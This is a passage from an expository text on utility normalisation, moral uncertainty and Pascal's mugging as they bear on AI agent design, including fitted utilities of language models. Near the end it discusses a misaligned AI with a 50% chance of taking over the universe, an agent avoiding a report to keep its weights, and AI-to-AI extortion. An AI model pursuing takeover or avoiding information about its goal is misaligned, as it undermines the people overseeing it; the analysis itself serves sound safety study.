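Fallenstein and Stiennon show that a hypothesis affects the agent's choices only through the product of its probability and its scale. Let P(m) be the probability of hypothesis m and u_m its utility function. Let low_m be the lowest value of u_m, and scale_m the difference between its highest and lowest values. The normalised function n_m = (u_m − low_m) / scale_m then runs from 0 to 1, and the expected utility of a strategy s is

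Σ P(m) · E[u_m | m, s] = Σ P(m) · scale_m · E[n_m | m, s] + Σ P(m) · low_m.

The last sum is the same for every strategy, so it cannot affect the choice. Dividing the rest by the total of P(m) · scale_m over all hypotheses leaves

Σ L(m) · E[n_m | m, s], where L(m) = P(m) · scale_m / Σ P(m′) · scale_m′.

The loudness L(m) of hypothesis m is its probability times its scale, divided by the sum of these products over all hypotheses. Suppose hypothesis A has a probability of 0.9 and a scale of 1, while B has a probability of 0.1 and a scale of 20. Their products are 0.9 and 2, so A's loudness is 0.9/2.9, or about 31%, and B's is 2/2.9, or about 69%. If the two hypotheses recommend opposite actions and the same fraction of each one's utility range is at stake, the agent follows B. It would follow A if B's scale were below 9.

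This is the earlier formula for effective probability with k = 20. As before, it requires that the agent cannot influence the event, which here is which goal is right. If it could, the low_m terms would no longer cancel, and the agent could gain by steering its own learning, like the child who chose which parent to ask. Loudness does not distort the agent's beliefs about the rest of the world given that m is the right goal, because every world in which that is true gets the same factor.

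A designer who sets both a probability and a scale for each hypothesis is therefore setting more numbers than the agent's choices depend on. Fallenstein and Stiennon suggest choosing the loudness, which is the product of the two, directly. They consider the objection that probabilities have a meaning of their own, and that a designer's intuitions about them would be lost in the product. They accept this for probabilities but doubt that people have similar intuitions about scale. The difficulty of setting a scale is clearest when an agent infers a person's utility function from their choices, because the choices give no meaning to the claim that the person's preferences would be twice as strong under one hypothesis as under another.

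### Rules for fixing the scale

Suppose a robot gardener can leave a lawn alone, dig a pond, plant vegetables or plant fruit trees. It has two hypotheses about what its owner wants:

- Under the pond hypothesis, only the pond has any value, so the four plans score 0, 0, 0 and 1 in some order.
- Under the food hypothesis, the vegetables and the fruit trees are equally good and the other plans are worthless, so the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1.

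Range normalisation gives each hypothesis the same difference between its best and worst scores. Both differences are already 1, so the hypotheses get equal weight if they are equally probable.

Variance normalisation instead gives each function the same average squared distance from its mean. The pond scores have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of (3 × 0.25² + 0.75²)/4 = 0.1875. The food scores have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. To set both variances to 1, the designer divides each function by its standard deviation (the square root of its variance), which is 0.433 for the pond scores and 0.5 for the food scores. The difference between the best and worst scores then becomes 2.31 for the pond hypothesis and 2 for the food hypothesis.

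The choice of normalisation can change what the robot does. If the pond hypothesis has a probability of 0.48, the pond is worth 0.48 and the vegetables 0.52 under range normalisation, so the robot plants vegetables. Under variance normalisation, the pond is worth 0.48 × 2.31 = 1.11 and the vegetables 0.52 × 2 = 1.04, so the robot digs the pond.

The table compares these rules with four others and gives all four plans equal weight. Each rule divides a hypothesis's utilities by the quantity in that rule's row.

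| Quantity made equal | Pond hypothesis | Food hypothesis | Loudness of the pond hypothesis if both are equally probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Standard deviation (variance) | 0.433 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Average difference between two random plans | 0.375 | 0.5 | 57% |
| Average distance from the median | 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Mean minus worst | 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% |
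| Best minus mean | 0.75 | 0.5 | 40% |

In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), Armstrong interprets several of these quantities as prices. The range is the most utility an agent would pay to take control from a nemesis who would choose the worst plan. Best minus mean is the most it would pay to take control from someone choosing at random. The average difference is what it would pay, on average, to swap the worse of two random plans for the better. Variance has no such interpretation because it depends on squared utilities. Armstrong has long liked best minus mean because he sees an agent's job as moving the outcome from random to best.

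The rules agree when the hypotheses are exactly symmetric, which Armstrong calls the one clear and easy case. If the owner is equally likely to want only the pond or only the lawn, every rule gives the two hypotheses the same scale.

### The argument for variance

In 2000, Ted Lockhart proposed a range rule for moral theories, which equalises their maximum and minimum values. Andrew Sepielli objected that this seemed arbitrary, since one could equalise the mean and maximum instead. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) reply in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that some rules are fairer than others. Their principle of equal say is that theories with equal probability should have equal influence over the agent's decisions.

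The last two rules in the table have a bias that counts against them. Suppose a third hypothesis is that the owner dislikes the pond and finds the other plans equally good, so the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. This is the pond hypothesis with the 0s and 1s swapped, and there seems to be no reason to weight it differently. But its best score exceeds its mean by only 0.25, compared with 0.75 for the pond hypothesis, so the best-minus-mean rule gives it three times the scale. The mean-minus-worst rule instead gives the pond hypothesis three times the scale.

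Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object to range normalisation with the example of Sophie, who could lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. She assigns 1% probability to an absolutist theory that forbids lying, and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony and whose best is ten billion happy lives. If a life of agony counts as −1 and a happy life as +1, utilitarianism has a range of 20 billion. Saving a family of four is worth only four of those units, while the difference between lying and not lying is the absolutist theory's whole range. Range normalisation therefore makes the case against lying about fifty million times as strong as the case for it.

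Normalizing by variance reduces this advantage if utilitarianism's extremes are rare, but they have to be extraordinarily rare to change the answer. Suppose half of all options involve lying, and the two extremes account for nearly all of the variance in utilitarian value. Sophie should then lie to save four people only if the extremes together make up less than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the total weight. The example is a good objection to normalizing by range, but it doesn't show that normalizing by variance gives the intended result.

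Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two mathematical arguments. One starts from the fact that a theory has no influence on any decision if it values all options equally. They measure any other theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. For the pond scores, the nearest such theory gives every plan 0.25, and the ordinary geometric distance to it is √(3 × 0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.87. For the food scores, the nearest one gives every plan 0.5, and the distance is √(4 × 0.5²) = 1. With a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so making the distances equal also makes the variances equal.

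Other measures of distance support other rules. Measuring distance by the largest difference on any one option supports using the range, while measuring it by the sum of the differences supports using the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that geometric distance isn't obviously correct, though it has the advantage of treating every direction alike.

Their other argument adapts the idea of voting power. Suppose an agent has combined all its other theories and then adds a theory T with a tiny probability p. T can reverse the choice between options A and B only if the other theories' combined values for them differ by less than about p|T(A) − T(B)|. If the agent knows nothing about how the other theories compare A and B, the chance of such a small gap is proportional to |T(A) − T(B)|. The gain from reversing the choice, as measured by T, is also |T(A) − T(B)|.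 The expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of this difference, which averages twice the variance of T's values when the two options are chosen at random.

If only T's chance of changing the decision matters, the same reasoning leads to the average difference instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the size of the gain should matter too. They prefer variance because it is the only rule both arguments can support.

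The voting argument depends heavily on the assumption of ignorance. Even with equal variances, a theory that usually agrees with the others will seldom change a decision, while one that usually disagrees with them may change many.

### Which options to count

Suppose the robot's list contains two designs for the pond, and both hypotheses give them the same score. Each hypothesis now gives a score of 1 to two of the five plans, so their scores have equal variance. If the pond hypothesis has a probability of 0.48, the robot switches from digging a pond to planting vegetables only because the pond is listed twice. Duplicates do not affect range normalisation.

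Armstrong also objects that variance can respond to irrelevant information. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be sent to the front garden or the back garden. Two hypotheses have equal variance, and one concerns only the front garden while the other concerns only the back. The robot then learns that, if it is in the front, it will first see a distant star that is equally likely to look slightly red or blue. Its policy can now specify a separate plan for each colour. A random policy will often choose well for one colour and badly for the other, so the values of the policies lie closer to their mean, and the variance of the front-garden hypothesis halves. Normalising the variance then multiplies that hypothesis by √2 (about 1.41), even though neither hypothesis places any value on the star.

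The range doesn't change, because the best policy makes the best choice for both colours and the worst policy makes the worst choice for both. In *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, range is the only one of five rules to pass all of Armstrong's tests for duplicates, irrelevant observations and reversed theories.

Range still depends on which options are listed. A commenter on *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* warned that someone could rig the weights by including impossible outcomes that only one theory considers very good or very bad. For example, adding an impossible garden worth 10 under the food hypothesis and 0 under the pond hypothesis increases the food hypothesis's range tenfold. Normalisation then reduces that hypothesis to a tenth of its former weight in every real choice. The commenter also saw a counterargument, that an agent setting its weights before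 it knows what is possible should perhaps not change them when it finds out.

To address the problem of counting, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight options by the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence. Two designs for the same pond can then share the weight of one. An outlandish option gets very little weight, so it hardly affects the variance, although it still affects the range. If the impossible garden has a weight of one in a million, it adds about 0.0001 to the variance. The difficulty now lies in the prior, because two agents with the same hypotheses but different priors will scale them differently.

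An agent can normalise separately for each decision, as Lockhart proposed, or once for all decisions. Separate normalisation is easier, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that it can make an agent's choices circular. In their example, an agent gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to theories R, S and T, which value three options as follows.

| | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
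| Option A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Option B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Option C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, normalising gives each theory's preferred option a value of 1 and the other 0, so the agent chooses the option favoured by the theories with more total probability. It chooses B over A by 0.7 to 0.3, C over B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A over C by 0.6 to 0.4, which forms a cycle. If the agent instead normalises once over all three options, A is worth 0.9, B 1.0 and C 1.1 on the scale in the table, and the cycle disappears.

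Normalising once also allows some decisions to matter more than others under a given theory. A decision about lying, for example, can matter a great deal to a Kantian and little to a utilitarian. But the agent then has to know roughly where each option lies among all the options it might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing which choices are correct, and that finding a usable procedure is a separate question. This reply is less helpful to a designer, who has to give the agent a procedure.

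### Rules that avoid a list of options

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested giving one dollar the same value under every theory, which would keep remote possibilities from determining the agent's behaviour. But a theory under which money matters little would have its utilities scaled up enormously. The commenter also found that the rule could gradually reduce spending on a theory to nothing. Suppose a theory's utility is the logarithm of the money spent on it. An extra dollar adds more utility when less is being spent, so the rule lowers the theory's scale. The agent then spends even less on it, which lowers the scale again.

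In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong proposed comparing each theory's best policy with a "random dictator" policy, which picks a theory at random, according to the theories' probabilities, and follows its recommendation. This comparison needs no list of options, and duplicates don't affect it.

However, the rule counts probability twice. Suppose two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and each assigns a utility of 1 to a different plan and 0 to all others. The random dictator scores 0.9 on average under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second, which are 0.1 and 0.9 short of the best possible scores. Dividing each hypothesis's probability by its shortfall gives weights of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so odds of 9:1 become 81:1. Armstrong noticed this effect but was unsure how serious it was. The fixes he considered made the weights jump in some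 cases.

### Theories that really have more at stake

All these rules can erase information if the hypotheses already share a unit. Suppose human welfare has the same value under two equally probable hypotheses, but animal welfare has value only under the second. Human welfare can vary by at most 10 units and animal welfare by at most 30, so the hypotheses have ranges of 10 and 40. The agent can produce either 2 units of human welfare or 6 units of animal welfare. On the shared scale, the first option is worth 2 and the second is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the agent helps the animals. After range normalisation, the options are worth 0.5 × 2/10 + 0.5 × 2/40 = 0.125 and 0.5 × 6/40 = 0.075, so it helps the humans. The rule gives human welfare less weight under the second hypothesis only because animal welfare also has value under it.

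Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss the related objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If a theory implies that little is at stake, perhaps the agent should represent it that way. They disagree with one another about whether giving theories an equal say bears on how the theories really compare. They still think it could guide an agent when theories have no common unit, or when a true common unit would let an improbable theory dominate nearly every decision. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue for variance as a rule for theories that nobody can compare, in the chapter *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting* of *Moral Uncertainty*.

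That restriction handles the example of human and animal welfare, because those hypotheses share a unit. It doesn't help an agent that is unsure whether two hypotheses share one. Using a true common unit also means that hypotheses with enormous stakes could dominate the agent's decisions, so a designer would have to limit their influence in some other way.

New information about the world can produce the same conflict within a single theory. A commenter on Armstrong's random-dictator post imagined an agent that normalises average and total utilitarianism before it knows the size of the universe. Suppose the total utilitarian stakes are 1 in a small universe and 1 million in a large one, and the agent gives the large one a probability of 1%. The expected stakes are about 10,000, so the agent divides total utilitarian utilities by that number. Total utilitarianism then has normalised stakes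 of about 100 if the universe is large and 0.0001 if it is small, while average utilitarianism has stakes of 1 in both cases. If the agent considers the theories equally probable, total utilitarianism gets about 99% of the weight in a large universe and 0.01% in a small one.

Armstrong considered normalising separately for each size of universe, which would give the theories equal weight in small and large universes. But this leaves out the total utilitarian's view that much more is at stake in a large universe, and Armstrong had no solution that satisfied him.

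### The value of asking about the goal

Fallenstein and Stiennon point out that an uncertain agent, unlike a society whose members disagree, can gather evidence about which hypothesis is right, for example by asking a human. People with conflicting interests may have no such question to settle. How the utilities under each hypothesis are scaled affects how much the agent will sacrifice for an answer.

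Suppose hypotheses A and B have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and recommend different actions. A's recommended action scores 1 under A and 0 under B. B's recommended action scores k under B and 0 under A, where k is B's scale relative to A's. If the agent doesn't ask which hypothesis is right, its best expected score is the larger of 0.9 and 0.1k. If it asks and gets a perfectly reliable answer, its expected score is 0.9 + 0.1k, because it always takes the right action.

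Suppose also that asking takes time, which reduces the value of whatever the agent then does by a fraction c. The agent should ask if (1 − c)(0.9 + 0.1k) is greater than the larger of 0.9 and 0.1k. This is true when c is less than the smaller of those two numbers divided by their sum.

| Scale of B | Action without asking | Loudness of B | Largest share of value the agent would give up for an answer |
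|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | Either | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | B's | 69% | 31% |
| 1,000 | B's | 99.1% | 0.9% |

The agent is most willing to ask people about its goal when the utility functions of its hypotheses have the same scale. If one hypothesis has a much larger scale than the rest, the agent acts almost as if it already knew its goal, even if it considers that hypothesis improbable. A designer who wants the agent to consult people therefore has to check the scales as well as the probabilities.

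The scale can also be chosen to match the value of information. Armstrong notes in *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* that best minus mean is the utility an agent gains by discovering its utility function if it would otherwise act at random. Setting this difference to 1 for every hypothesis makes the discovery worth 1 whichever hypothesis is true.

Recalculating the scales later can give the agent a reason to avoid learning. Suppose B's scale is 20, and reading a report would make the agent recalculate it as 1 without changing either probability. Before reading it, the agent values B's action at 2 and A's at 0.9. It knows that it would take A's action after reading the report, so it would give up as much as 1.1 to leave the report unread. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues normalise with the agent's original prior partly to prevent such conflicts between its earlier and later choices.

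### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers can fit a utility function to a language model's choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this for 23 models, including GPT-4o, using 500 outcomes such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model pairs of outcomes and asked which it preferred. Because the order of the options can influence the answer, they asked each question ten times in each order.

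They then gave each outcome x a normal distribution of utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and fitted these numbers to the model's answers. The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.25, the model should choose x about 92% of the time. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random.

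The formula does not fix a scale, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation, or adding 5 to every mean, leaves all the predicted choices the same. The analyst must choose a convention, such as giving the 500 means an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is variance normalisation, and it depends on the list of outcomes just as the robot's depended on its list of plans. An analyst could instead use the randomness in a model's answers as the unit. A model that answered more consistently would then appear to have stronger preferences.

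Comparisons within one model don't depend on the convention. To find how a model trades one good for another, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve a · ln(N) + b to its utility for N units of each good. Suppose the curve is 2 ln(N) for lives saved in one country and 2 ln(N) + 4.6 for lives saved in another. One life in the second country is then worth about ten in the first, because 2 ln(10) is about 4.6. Multiplying both curves by 3 and adding 7 gives the same exchange rate. They estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, though models' answers to direct questions may contradict such a preference.

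A fitted utility may still not measure what a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures. A person might choose $11 over $10 every time, and the formula would then assign the two amounts utilities that are far apart relative to the noise. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked the models about lotteries too. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its prizes, which is some evidence that the numbers also represent how the models compare risks.

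Comparisons between models are more limited. Mazeika and colleagues used cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers, and found that more capable models had more similar utilities. Multiplying one model's utilities by a positive number doesn't change the angle, but moving their zero point does. Neither change affects correlation, which they used to check whether a model's utilities stayed the same under different wordings. Both measures can show that two models have similar priorities, but not that one model cares more about human lives than the other does.

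Models may also interpret the outcomes differently. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a model that might assign a low utility to the news that cancer has been cured because it believes this has already happened. They saw little distortion of this kind in practice, but recommend giving models a shared baseline in future comparisons.

They also trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority preferences from 73.2% to 90.6%. Training on the shares of citizens who prefer each option avoids putting their utilities on one scale. But majority preferences between pairs of options can be circular, as in the example of theories R, S and T, and no utility function can represent circular preferences.

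## Limiting the influence of improbable outcomes with enormous stakes

An improbable hypothesis about an agent's goal can dominate its decisions if the stakes under that hypothesis are large enough. An improbable hypothesis about the world can do the same, even if the agent is certain of its goal. In the two-action example, A has an expected utility of 2 and B 3.2. If the agent considers one more possible world, with a probability of one in a trillion, in which A yields 10¹⁵ and B yields nothing, this adds 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ = 1,000 to A's expected utility. The agent then picks A, and the payoffs in all the likelier worlds hardly affect the choice. This world would also affect the agent's other choices, because if it plans to do A, raising the world's probability by one in 100 trillion is worth another 10.

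### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of eternity in heaven outweighs any finite loss. *Pascal's Muggle* describes a version in which a shabby stranger claims to be running our world as a computer simulation. He asks for $5 and promises to save a googolplex lives in return. A googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰.

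A low probability doesn't always offset enormous stakes, because the stakes can grow much faster than the probability falls. One common way of setting probabilities before seeing any evidence is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every bit needed to describe it. A claim that takes 332 bits then has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which would offset a promise to save a googol lives. Offsetting a promise to save a googolplex lives would take a description of more than a googol bits, and the stranger's claim is far simpler than that. If the agent keeps adding more bizarre hypotheses to its calculation, its expected utilities may never settle on a value.

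Another reply is that giving the $5 to a malaria charity might be just as likely to save a googolplex lives by some other far-fetched route. This may be a good reason to refuse the mugger, but the agent's choice would still depend on which of the two stories was slightly more probable.

The mugger's influence is the product of a probability and a utility, so a designer can limit it by reducing either one. The table compares three remedies in a case where the mugger makes a smaller promise of 10³⁰ lives, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ before any remedy is applied. In the last two columns, he has produced evidence that is 10²⁰ times as likely if his claim is true as if it is false.

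| Remedy | Lives that count | Probability used | Expected lives saved | Probability used after the evidence | Expected lives saved after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10³⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 1/2 | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| Cap utility at a billion lives | 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹¹ | 1/2 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Ignore probabilities below 10⁻¹⁵ | 10³⁰ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| Divide the probability by the number of lives | 10³⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 1 |

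If $5 given to a charity would save 0.001 lives on average, an agent with any of the three remedies refuses to pay the mugger at first but pays after seeing the evidence. The agent with the last remedy still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying when it pays.

### Capping utility

If an agent's utilities all lie between 0 and 1, no outcome can be better than another by more than 1. A promise that has probability p of being kept is therefore worth at most p. The agent won't give up 0.001 of expected utility for a promise less likely than 0.001 to be kept, whatever is promised. Range normalisation limits the influence of each hypothesis about the goal in a similar way.

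A capped agent still maximises expected utility, so its choices remain consistent. The cap doesn't affect its beliefs, so it learns from evidence as usual.

A hard ceiling makes the agent indifferent between saving a billion lives and saving 10³⁰, even if it could do either for certain. A smooth cap avoids this. For example, the function n/(n + 10⁹) gives 0.5 for saving a billion lives and 0.91 for saving ten billion, and it approaches 1 without reaching it. The online discussion *Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* suggests the arctangent, which has a similar shape.

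The function must have an upper limit, because diminishing returns alone are not enough, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. The logarithm of the number of lives saved grows very slowly, but the base-10 logarithm of a googolplex is still a googol. If the mugger promises to save a googolplex lives and the promise has a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰, its expected value on this scale is 10¹⁰.

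Diminishing returns could also make it easier to bargain with a misaligned AI. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If its utility is proportional to the resources it controls, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to prevent a rebellion. If its utility for a share r of the universe is instead r/(r + 10⁻⁶), rebelling has an expected utility of about 0.5, and the AI would prefer a guaranteed share of slightly more than a millionth. Forethought notes that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility.

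Capping an agent's utility does not by itself prevent extreme plans. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if it makes at least 100 paperclips and 0 otherwise, and its current plan has a 99.9% chance of success. By building a vast network of sensors to recount the paperclips, it could raise the chance to 99.99%. Its expected utility would rise by only 0.0009, but it will build the network if its utility doesn't depend on the resources used. Lowering the cap doesn't help, because the agent would still build the network for a smaller gain. The designer has to make the utility function account for resource use, for example by penalizing side effects.

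An agent near its cap can also give too much weight to improbable worlds. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the past was good, the total value of the world is already near the cap, so helping everyone alive might add only 10⁻⁹, whereas helping a few people might add 10⁻⁴ if the past was terrible. If the theory has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a policy that helps a few people only if the theory is true has an expected value of 10⁻⁸, ten times that of helping everyone.

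### Ignoring small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The results of the simplest version of this rule depend on how finely the agent divides up the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a raffle has two million tickets, each of which wins a slightly different holiday. A person with one ticket is certain to win a holiday, but the probability of each particular holiday is below the threshold, so the rule ignores them all.

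Beckstead and Thomas describe an improved version called tail discounting. The agent ignores the best and worst results of each option, up to a small total probability at each end, except to break ties. This solves the problem with the raffle, but if the threshold is 0.00001, the agent will still give up any certain benefit for a 0.000011 chance of a sufficiently large one. It would also rather have a chance just above the threshold of creating one life than a minutely lower chance, just below the threshold, of creating 10⁸⁰ lives.

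Ignoring small probabilities also makes an agent's choices inconsistent. As Christiano points out in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, the agent's preference between two lotteries can reverse when each is mixed with the same third lottery. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below 1% and can have either a 1.5% chance of 1,000 units of utility or 1 unit for certain. It prefers the gamble, which has an expected utility of 15. Now suppose a coin toss first decides whether the agent gets to choose at all. Before the toss, the gamble offers only a 0.75% chance of the prize, so the agent plans to take the certain unit. If it wins the toss, the chance rises to 1.5% and it switches to the gamble. This violates the independence condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and the agent might give up some utility to stop itself from switching.

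Small risks can also add up. An agent that ignores a one-in-a-million risk of disaster each time it acts has about a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster if it acts a million times.

The agent can still learn, as long as it stores the small probabilities and ignores them only when it makes a choice. If it deleted a hypothesis whenever its probability fell below the threshold, no later evidence could restore it. Even if the agent keeps these hypotheses, it has no reason to spend resources testing the mugger's claim when the chance of a positive result is below the threshold.

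### Lowering the probability of claims with high stakes

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that claims like the mugger's should start with a much lower probability. If N people exist, only a few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all N, so a randomly chosen person has roughly a 1/N chance of being in that position. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a leverage penalty. Saving N lives with a probability proportional to 1/N has the same expected value whatever N is, so the mugger can't make his offer more attractive by naming a bigger number. He can still make it more attractive by producing better evidence.

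The penalty can make an agent reject a hypothesis despite strong evidence for it. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger tears a hole in the sky and displays an image of himself at a keyboard, but the person he is mugging still refuses to believe that he will save a googolplex lives. Overcoming a prior probability of one in a googolplex would take about a googol bits of evidence, far more than a person's senses could supply. It would be more likely that the person's neurons had rearranged themselves at random to create the experience. Later, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data, but the person has to reject them because they imply that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex people.

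The penalty causes less trouble with stakes the size of the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the roughly hundred billion humans who have ever lived are responsible for whether it does. He estimates the prior probability of this at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send us about a million bits per second.

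In the table, the agent with the leverage penalty values the mugger's offer at one life after seeing the evidence, so it pays even though it gives his claim a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Yudkowsky found this unsatisfactory but had no better proposal than combining the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty.

If Hanson's argument is right, the low probability is accurate. A designer who doubts the argument but wants the agent to make the same choices could divide the utilities in each world by the number of people at stake there. As with Armstrong's rescaling, this works if the agent can't influence which of these worlds it is in. The agent could then accept the equations for dark energy and still give the googolplex people no more weight than the leverage penalty would.

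A reply under *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* argues that the penalty may not be enough. If one person can affect an enormous number of people, there could also be a world in which just as many people face ordinary decisions and all decide the same way. An ordinary decision would then have enormous stakes too.

### Why unbounded utilities conflict with basic principles

Christiano shows that leaving the utilities unbounded and accepting whatever gambles the agent makes can lead to contradictions. He considers a series of outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈, … in which X₁ is better than X₀, and each later outcome is more than twice as good as the one before, measured from X₀. The agent therefore prefers an even chance of X₂ or X₀ to getting X₁ for sure, an even chance of X₄ or X₀ to getting X₂ for sure, and so on.

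Now consider a lottery that gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, X₄ with probability 1/16, and so on forever. Suppose somebody improves every prize:

1. They replace X₀ with an even chance of X₀ or X₁, which the agent prefers.
2. They replace X₁ with an even chance of X₀ or X₂, X₂ with an even chance of X₀ or X₄, and so on.
3. In the new lottery, X₁ has half the old probability of X₀, which is 1/4. X₂ has half the old probability of X₁, which is 1/8, and the pattern continues. The remaining 1/2 goes to X₀.

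The new lottery is identical to the old one, but every prize has been replaced by something the agent prefers. The agent should therefore prefer the new lottery, which would mean preferring the lottery to itself. The proof relies on dominance, the principle that improving every part of a lottery improves the whole. It doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, or that its preferences are complete or transitive.

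The conflict is worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a lottery has prizes worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair the first prize with the second and the third with the fourth, the pairs contribute −0.25, −0.5625 and further negative amounts to the expected value, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. If we instead leave the first prize on its own and pair the second with the third, the contributions are 0.5, 0.375 and further positive amounts, so it seems better than nothing.

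Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to reject unbounded utilities, though he acknowledges that people can't simply choose what to care about. For somebody committed to unbounded utilities, he thinks the most appealing option is to stop representing uncertainty with probabilities.

A less drastic option is to exclude lotteries whose expected utility is infinite or undefined. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) extends several standard theories to unbounded utilities along these lines, covering cases such as normal distributions. Commenters on Christiano's post likewise argued that unbounded utilities are acceptable if extreme outcomes are improbable enough. Christiano replied that his own beliefs about how many happy people exist already seemed to have the problematic form. Another commenter argued that if an agent's probabilities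 depend on the simplicity of hypotheses, only a bounded utility function can be both computable and guaranteed a finite expected value. Such an agent would need either a cap on utility or a different way of assigning probabilities.

### Timidity and recklessness

A cap avoids these contradictions, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that every policy on tiny probabilities has serious drawbacks. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

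Any way of evaluating such tickets must have at least one of three properties:

- Recklessness: for any certain benefit and any tiny probability, some finite payoff is large enough to make the gamble better.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in the payoff can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: the ranking of the tickets violates the transitivity condition.

An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utilities have an upper limit and reckless if they don't. Ignoring small probabilities also makes an agent timid. A leverage penalty doesn't avoid the choice between timidity and recklessness, because the agent must still decide what to do once the probabilities are settled.

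A timid agent's choices can depend on things it cannot affect. Suppose the value of a world with n good lives is n/(n + 10⁹). Adding a million lives to an empty universe is worth about 0.001. If distant galaxies already contain a trillion good lives, adding the million is worth only about 10⁻⁹, so the agent would put far less effort into adding them.

Timidity can also involve extreme aversion to risk. Suppose a coin toss gives a person 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. They could instead choose a toss that gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the cap, they turn down the second toss to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

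Recklessness leads to other problems. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, so its expected value is infinite. A reckless agent would trade the winnings from one ticket, however large, for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas also show, under weak assumptions, that a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff.

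For gains, timidity looks like the safer fault to a designer, because a timid agent mostly passes up opportunities, while anyone who can make a big enough promise can control a reckless agent. Timidity is less attractive for losses, because a limit on how bad an outcome can be makes an agent willing to gamble on making a terrible situation far worse. Beckstead and Thomas consider this especially implausible.

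### Threats of extreme harm

A limit on losses may still be useful against extortion. In *Change utility, reduce extortion*, Armstrong (2017) imagines a friendly AI with an unbounded utility function U, and a second AI that threatens enormous harm unless the first obeys. Suppose U is currently 0, the second AI threatens to lower it to −10¹², and obeying reduces the chance of this by one in a million. Obeying is then worth a million units of utility, so the friendly AI would make very large concessions.

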